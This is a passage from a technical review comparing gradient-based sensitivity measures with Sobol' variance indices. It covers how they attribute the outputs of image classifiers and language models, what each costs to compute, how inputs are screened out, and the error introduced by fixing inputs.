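Grad-CAM's results suggest that the plain gradient's main weakness is its focus on individual pixels. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives of the class score over each feature map in the last convolutional layer and weights the maps by these averages. In the pointing game with ResNet50, Grad-CAM scored 90.4 percent on Pascal VOC and 57.3 percent on COCO, about the same as the Sobol' maps, and took only 0.015 seconds per image.

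Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that max-pooling is one reason pixel-level gradients look noisy. Max-pooling layers, which many image networks contain, pass on only the largest value in each small window. If a window contains 3.0 and 2.9, the derivative is 1 for the first value and 0 for the second. These derivatives are correct for a tiny change, but across an image they produce a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the fine detail in the gradients.

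Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the fine detail out of the gradients, choosing the amount for each method and network that maximised a combined score, insertion minus deletion, on training images. This made gradient methods competitive with Sobol' indices and other masking methods on that score. The filtered gradients also predicted the network's response to a perturbation almost as well as the originals did. Because they tuned the filtering to the combined score, the improvement does not prove that the fine detail was wrong. SmoothGrad needed no such tuning in the 2021 results for ResNet50V2, where its combined score was 0.315, compared with 0.249 for Sobol' indices and 0.189 for the plain gradient.

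The size of the step seems to matter too. *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (Sadeghi and Matwin, 2024) used several global measures to rank the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, then tested how well a few of the pixels identified the digit. Total Sobol' indices and Morris's measures did best, while the mean squared derivative $\nu_i$ was inconsistent. Morris's measures also average slopes, but over large steps, so their success suggests that the problem with $\nu_i$ is its tiny steps and not its use of slopes. However, the sample sizes ranged from 50 for Morris's measures to 1,000 for $\nu_i$, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

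The 2021 comparison shows that the raw gradient of each pixel is a poor guide to which regions a classifier depends on. It doesn't show that variance is a better basis for attribution than derivatives, because the Sobol' method also used larger regions and larger changes to the input. Summing Integrated Gradients within the same 121 cells before scoring them would separate these effects.

### Removing words

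A word can't be faded like a pixel, so Fel and colleagues removed every word whose mask value was 0.5 or less. They tested the method on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, deleting up to 20 words per sentence in order of importance. Occlusion did best on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify sentiment, scoring 0.531 (lower is better) against 0.662 for Sobol' indices and 0.684 for the plain gradient. A variant that gives each Sobol' index the sign of the word's occlusion effect scored 0.598.

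Fel and colleagues blame the masks, which remove half the words on average, often including those that carry the sentiment. When the masks removed only 5 percent of the words, the signed variant's score improved to 0.527, about the same as occlusion's.

The improvement has a simple explanation. Suppose each word disappears with a small probability $p$, so that usually at most one is missing. If removing word $j$ alone changes the output by $\delta_j$, the output variance is about $p\sum_j\delta_j^2$, and the total index of word $i$ approaches

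$$\frac{\delta_i^2}{\sum_j\delta_j^2}.$$

With the signs added, this gives the same ranking as occlusion. So the Sobol' method did best on words when it was close to occlusion, which needs only one extra run of the network per word.

The poor scores are also weaker evidence against the gradient methods than they seem, because the test removes whole words, whereas the methods' derivatives describe small shifts in a word's embedding.

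### Brightness, rotation and other alterations

The random alterations can also be changes in recognisable conditions, such as lighting or camera angle. For example, the polynomial chaos study by Bahr and colleagues divided the variance in a weld classifier's output among brightness, rotation and tilt. This requires only three inputs instead of 121, and the results are easier to act on because a factory can adjust its lamps but not individual pixels.

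The results depend strongly on the range allowed for each factor. In the weld study, brightness varied from 0 to twice its original value, rotation by up to 30 degrees each way and tilt by up to 20. At zero brightness the image is black and rotating it changes nothing, so this range builds in some interaction between brightness and rotation. The same issue affects the car emblem results, where illumination ranged from 0 to 7,000 lux. Limiting illumination to the levels that occur in the factory might well reduce the large interaction in the emblem results.

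Gradients can also measure sensitivity to conditions such as rotation. Multiplying the Jacobian by the rate at which each pixel changes as the image rotates gives the classifier's response to a slight rotation, but not to one of 30 degrees.

In *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) applied the approach to units inside three image classifiers. They altered each image in up to seven ways at once, including blurring it, erasing a rectangle and changing the colours, and calculated how much each alteration contributed to the variance of a unit's activation. They treated all the parameters of one alteration, such as the size and position of the erased rectangle, as a single input. They drew images from the whole dataset and included the image's class as another input, so these indices are global.

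All three networks were highly sensitive to the removal of colour, which fits their loss of accuracy. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 69.7 percent to 55.9 percent on greyscale images and to 55.3 percent when the hue changed. Mirroring the image hardly affected accuracy, but some internal units still responded to it, so a large variance share inside a network does not imply an effect on its output.

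The order of the alterations had a low first-order index but a high total index. Order matters little by itself, but it changes the effects of the other alterations. For instance, a rotation also moves an erased rectangle if the erasure came first.

### Language models

Before analysing a language model, one has to choose the inputs and the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists words, sentences, retrieved documents and system prompts among the possible inputs, and the score of a single token or the correctness of an answer among the possible outputs. Choosing the input unit is like choosing the grid for an image.

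Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, mask random sets of words or sentences and record how the output changes. If $S$ is the set of words that remain, they write the output as

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T),$$

where $T$ runs over all groups of words and $|S \cap T|$ is the number of words in $T$ that remain. When each word has an independent 50 percent chance of remaining, this is exactly the decomposition behind Sobol' indices, and $F(T)^2$ is the variance due to group $T$. In the running example with multipliers of 0 or 1, the squares are 0.25 for $x_1$ and 2.25 each for $x_2$, $x_3$ and their pair. The groups containing $x_2$ account for 4.5 out of 7, which gives the total index of 0.64 found earlier.

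The method is designed for interactions like the one between "never" and "fails" in "Her acting never fails to impress". Attribution methods that score each word separately give both words positive scores, although only the combination is positive. Masking only "never" turns the model's prediction negative.

A hundred words form about $10^{30}$ groups, so Kang and colleagues assume that only a few groups matter and choose the masks to identify those groups. This still takes about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the masked outputs, using the fact that the parts of an influential group tend to be influential too. The trees do less well when the parts are not influential.

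Both studies evaluate a method by how much of the variance it predicts under new random masks. Their own methods score higher on this measure than methods that ignore interactions, such as a linear regression on the masks. As with deletion, the test uses the same kind of alteration as the methods themselves. Neither study compares its method with gradient methods, so the results don't show whether gradients would do worse.

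Variance shares can also compare parts of a prompt across many prompts. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to study small changes in wording, and an analysis of variance to compare the question with the template around it. In existing models, the template influenced the logits more than the question did. This result is global and presumably depends on how varied the templates and questions were.

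In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compare a variance index with a gradient method inside two small language models. They divide GPT-2 small into 24 components, two per layer, and replace a component's output at the last position of the prompt with its output for a similar prompt. The index is half the mean squared change in the model's preference for the correct answer, divided by the variance of that preference. It is modelled on the total Sobol' index, but it can exceed 1 because the components are not independent. They exclude cases where it does.

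On questions of fact, a component in the first layer ranked first by the variance index but thirteenth by AtP\*, a gradient-based method. In one example, "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the replacement moved the right answer from first place to 95th in the model's predictions. Setting the component's output to zero did much less damage, and a ranking based on zeroing placed it only ninth. Zeroing is a large change and involves no gradients, so derivatives can't be the only reason other methods underrate this component. The choice of replacement also matters. On another task, identifying who receives something in a sentence, the gradient method and the variance index both ranked the same late component near the top.

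## What each approach costs, and how to use them together

Pick-freeze sampling with $N$ rows takes $N(d+2)$ runs of a model with $d$ inputs, so each additional input adds $N$ runs. According to Kucherenko, a sampled gradient takes about as much computation as five runs, regardless of the number of inputs, if the code supports reverse-mode differentiation. Finite differences take $d+1$ runs per gradient, which removes nearly all of the advantage over pick-freeze sampling. With 1,000 samples, the computation required, measured in model runs, is as follows.

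| Inputs | Sobol' indices | Gradients, reverse mode | Gradients, finite differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 8 (diabetes network) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 68 (Merced network) | 70,000 | 5,000 | 69,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,002,000 | 5,000 | 1,001,000 |

Comparing the two methods at the same number of samples probably makes Sobol' indices look less demanding than they are. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021) reports that each index often needs between 10,000 and 100 million samples in practice. Roustant and colleagues report that industrial studies that average squared derivatives use 100 to 1,000.

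Cleaves, Alexanderian and colleagues (2019), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity analysis for models with high-dimensional inputs and functional outputs*, give a partial explanation. If the squared derivative always lies between $a$ and $b$, the variance of an estimate of $\nu$ from $N$ random points is at most

$$\frac{(b-\nu)(\nu-a)}{N}.$$

In the two-input house-price model, the squared derivative for size is either 10,000 or 90,000 and $\nu$ is 50,000, so 100 points give a standard error of at most 4,000, or 8 percent of $\nu$. For the single sigmoid unit with slope parameter 1,000, squared slopes run from 0 to 62,500, and by the same formula the standard error could be nearly twice $\nu$. Estimating $\nu$ from gradients takes few samples when the slopes are fairly even, but an analyst can't know in advance whether they are.

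### Several outputs

One run of a network produces all its outputs, so pick-freeze sampling yields Sobol' indices for every output without extra runs. Reverse mode needs a separate backward pass for each output. If each output's gradient takes roughly as much computation as five runs, gradients lose their advantage at about 200 outputs for a network with 1,000 inputs. The study of cyclone Xynthia avoided this problem by differentiating a single number, the kinetic energy in one region.

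For a model with several outputs, Cleaves and colleagues average an input's total indices for the separate outputs, weighting each by that output's variance. The Poincaré bound on this aggregated total index is the sum of the input's $\nu_i$ over the outputs, multiplied by the Poincaré constant and divided by the sum of the outputs' variances. When the output is a whole curve, such as the number of people infected during a cholera epidemic, they first approximate the curve by a few uncorrelated components and then differentiate only those.

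Another shortcut is to multiply each output by +1 or −1 at random, add the results and run one backward pass. If two outputs have derivatives of 3 and 4 with respect to an input, the squared derivative of the sum is 49 when the signs agree and 1 when they differ. The average is 25, which equals $3^2 + 4^2$. One pass per sample is therefore enough for any number of outputs, although the random signs add noise.

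Aggregation can hide an input that matters only to a low-variance output. If two outputs have variances of 99 and 1, an input that completely determines the second and has no effect on the first has an aggregated index of 0.01. Standardising the outputs first would raise the index to 0.5.

### Screening first, then dividing the variance

Gradients take little compute and Sobol' indices have a clearer meaning, which suggests an analysis in two stages. The first stage computes the derivative bound on each total index and discards inputs whose bounds are small enough. The second estimates Sobol' indices for the rest. For 1,000 inputs and $N = 1{,}000$, the compute needed depends on how many inputs remain after the first stage.

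| Analysis | Screening | Sobol' indices | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 1,002,000 | 1,002,000 |
| 20 inputs survive | 5,000 | 22,000 | 27,000 |
| 200 inputs survive | 5,000 | 202,000 | 207,000 |

If each run of a simulation takes a minute, the direct analysis takes almost two years on one processor, and the two-stage analysis takes 19 days if 20 inputs remain after screening. For a small network that can process a million inputs quickly, the direct analysis is simpler and avoids mistakes in screening.

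Screening usually applies a threshold to each input separately, and Roustant and colleagues mention 5 percent. This can discard inputs that together account for all of the output's variance. If the output is the sum of 1,000 independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, every input has a total index of 0.001 and a bound of 0.0012, so a 5 percent threshold discards all of them.

The remedy is to sort the bounds from smallest to largest and discard inputs in that order while the sum of their bounds stays within a tolerance, typically 0.01. Kucherenko quotes a theorem that the remaining inputs then account for at least 99 percent of the variance on their own. For the sum of 1,000 inputs, this rule discards only eight, because screening saves a lot only when a few inputs dominate, and here none do. An active subspace would suit this function better, because the output depends on a single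 combination of the inputs.

The choice of rule also matters for the flood simulator Mascaret. Two of its inputs have bounds of 0.029 and 0.017, so a 5 percent threshold applied to each input separately would drop both. But their bounds add up to 4.6 percent, not counting the 32 inputs with bounds near zero. A 1 percent tolerance would keep both inputs.

The sum of the bounds can overestimate the inputs' joint share of the variance, because it counts an interaction once for each input involved. In the running example, the bounds for $x_2$ and $x_3$ sum to 1, although together they account for only half the variance. Kucherenko also gives a single bound for a group of uniform inputs, but it is never lower than the sum of the individual bounds.

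The second stage can check the discarded inputs directly by continuing to vary them and treating them all as one extra input. This takes 1,000 more runs, for one more matrix that copies $A$ but takes all the discarded columns from $B$. Using the screening points as $A$ offsets these runs, because their outputs are already available, so the second stage still takes 22,000 runs. The check estimates the group's total index and can reveal mistakes that no derivative bound would, such as discarding an input that acts through a hard threshold.

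Some analyses stop after the first stage. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Information Gain in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (Chowdhary, Alexanderian and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a set of measurements improves an estimate of an unknown quantity, such as the slip along a fault after an earthquake, and how this improvement depends on uncertain parameters of the physical model. Computing Sobol' indices would take too many evaluations, so the paper uses the derivative bounds instead.

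Small derivative-based bounds on the total Sobol' indices are trustworthy evidence that inputs have little influence, but the order of the large bounds is less reliable. Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2025) go a little too far in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* when they state that mean squared derivatives cannot rank inputs, since the bounds ranked the influential inputs of both flood models in the same order as the total indices did. But those models respond fairly smoothly. Functions whose derivatives change substantially over short distances, as in a two-parameter illustration by Chowdhary and colleagues, can have bounds far above their total indices.

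### What it costs to fix an input

Discarding an input often means fixing it at one value. Fixing $x_i$ at a random value from its distribution produces the same kind of pair that pick-freeze sampling uses for the total index, with every other input shared. The total index is half the average squared difference between such pairs, relative to the output variance, so the expected relative squared error is

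$$E[\delta] = 2\,S_{Ti}.$$

No function of the inputs other than $x_i$ can approximate the network's output with a relative squared error below $S_{Ti}$. *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) shows that this minimum holds for dependent inputs too. Averaging the output over $x_i$ given the other inputs achieves the minimum. Fixing $x_i$ at a random value instead doubles the error on average when the inputs are independent. With dependent inputs, the error can be much larger, because the fixed value may be impossible in combination with the other inputs.

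The factor of two is an average over the fixed value, and the error at a particular value can be much smaller or larger. Take $f = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2x_3$ with independent standard normal inputs, where $x_2$ has a total index of about 0.01. Fixing $x_2$ at $c$ gives a relative squared error of about $0.01(1+c^2)$, which is 1 percent at $c = 0$, 2 percent on average and 17 percent at $c = 4$. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* is therefore wrong to say that an input with a small total index can safely be fixed at any value in its range.

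Nikishova, Comi and Hoekstra (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis based dimension reduction of multiscale models*, use a version of the result that limits the risk of an unlucky value:

$$P\!\left(\delta < \left(1+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)S_{Ti}\right) > 1-\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a total index of 0.01, the error is below 11 percent of the variance with a probability above 90 percent. This is because the error is never below $S_{Ti}$ and averages $2S_{Ti}$, so the excess over $S_{Ti}$ averages $S_{Ti}$ and can rarely be many times larger. The bound is conservative. In the example above, fewer than 0.2 percent of random values of $x_2$ produce an error over 11 percent.

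They also measured the effect of fixing inputs. In a model of a chemical reaction, one input had a total index of 0.072 for the starting concentration. Fixing it at its mean changed the standard deviation of the predicted concentration by at most 3.5 percent at any time. This fits the theory, since removing 7.2 percent of a variance lowers the standard deviation by 3.7 percent. In a second model, they fixed two inputs with total indices below 0.0004, and the standard deviation changed by up to 1.1 percent. The indices imply a reduction of only about 0.03 percent, so most of the change was presumably sampling error.

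Screening has to use the final output. Nikishova and colleagues give a counterexample with two intermediate quantities,

$$u = x_1 + \beta x_2, \qquad v = (1-\beta)x_1 - \beta x_3,$$

where the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the final output depends only on $u - v$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the total index of $x_2$ for $u$ is just under 0.01. But $u - v = \beta(x_1+x_2+x_3)$, so all three inputs are equally important to the final output. The same thing can happen in a classifier if $u$ and $v$ are the logits of two classes. An analyst who screened inputs on one logit could discard an input that helps to decide the class.

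### Using gradients to estimate Sobol' indices

Gradients can also make Sobol' indices easier to estimate. The Poincaré chaos expansions of Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues are surrogates whose squared coefficients give the indices, as in polynomial chaos. Fitting one to $N$ outputs gives $N$ equations for the coefficients, and adding the gradients with respect to the $d$ inputs increases this to $N(d+1)$.

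The first test function is a product of four bell-shaped curves, one for each input. With terms up to order eight, the surrogate has 495 coefficients. Fifty points supply 50 equations from function values alone, or 250 when gradients are included. Both are fewer than the number of coefficients, so the fitting method favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero. The second test is the simplified flood model with eight inputs.

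For the same number of points, gradients improved the surrogates and the estimated total indices in both tests. Whether they save computation depends on how much computation each gradient takes. The table compares sample sizes that gave similar accuracy and converts the gradient-based sizes into numbers of runs under two assumptions about the computation per gradient.

| Test function | Points without gradients | Points with gradients | Runs, if a gradient costs one extra run | Runs, at five per point |
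|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four inputs | 100 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| Eight inputs | 160 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues mainly assume the lower of the estimates for how much computation a gradient takes, which gives a twofold saving on the test function with four inputs and a fourfold saving on the one with eight. With Kucherenko's higher estimate, gradients save nothing with four inputs and a moderate amount with eight. With finite differences, the saving roughly vanishes in both cases. The benefit should grow with the number of inputs, because each gradient supplies more equations for the same computation, but two small test functions provide little evidence of how much.

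Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet use gradients to choose which simulations to run. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the output and its gradient at any point, together with the uncertainty of each prediction. The procedure starts from $5d$ evenly spread runs. For each candidate point, it draws several plausible outputs from the surrogate's predictions and calculates how much each would reduce the uncertainty in the squared gradient across the whole input range. It runs the simulation at the best candidate, updates the surrogate and repeats until it has added $10d$ runs.

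On standard test functions with 2 to 15 inputs, with each test repeated 30 times, this method gave the most accurate estimates of $\nu_i$. Its estimates of total Sobol' indices were about as accurate as those of competing methods, and in several cases more accurate, but randomly chosen points sometimes did best. Considering the whole input range seems to be important. A simpler rule, which picked the point where the gradient was most uncertain, repeatedly chose points at the edges of the range and often chose the same point again.

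Lambert and colleagues also applied the method to a simplified model of how strips of vegetation keep pesticides out of streams. The model has seven inputs, so the method was limited to 105 runs in total. Pick-freeze sampling on the simulation itself would take 9,000 runs with $N = 1{,}000$. Two of the inputs describe the soil, and only certain combinations of their values are possible, so the team added a penalty that steers the search away from impossible soils.

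The method does not need derivatives from the simulation, so it works with old code that cannot compute them. It uses the surrogate's gradients instead. A surrogate built from 105 runs may smooth over a ripple or a narrow threshold, in which case the gradients will not guide the search toward that feature.

### Matching the measure to the question

The table's measures for dropping and ranking inputs assume that the inputs are independent. When they aren't, the simplest way to keep using these measures is usually to group the dependent inputs.

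| Question | Measure | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would change this one prediction? | The Jacobian at that input | It gives the direction and rate of the response for this case | Rerunning the network with a realistic change gives a different answer from the linear estimate |
| Does the output rise or fall with an input? | The mean derivative, with its standard deviation | It keeps the sign, which squared derivatives and Sobol' indices lose | The standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the direction may differ between cases |
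| Which inputs can be dropped? | The sum of the derivative bounds, then the total index of the dropped group | Small bounds guarantee a small loss of variance, and gradients are cheap | The data have gaps, the output has jumps, or the group's total index exceeds the summed bounds by more than sampling error |
| Which inputs matter most overall? | Total Sobol' indices | They include interactions and do not depend on units | Confidence intervals overlap, or a surrogate's indices differ by less than Panin's error limit, $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ |
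| Which inputs interact? | The gap between total and first-order indices, then the four-output comparison for each pair | The gap shows which inputs take part, and the comparison works even for ReLU networks | The gap is no larger than the sampling error, or automatic differentiation returns crossed derivatives of exactly zero |
| Could a small change flip a decision? | Derivatives at many individual inputs, especially near the cut-off, followed by reruns | A steep effect on a few cases barely alters a variance share | The largest derivative keeps growing as the sample grows, so the worst case may still be missing |
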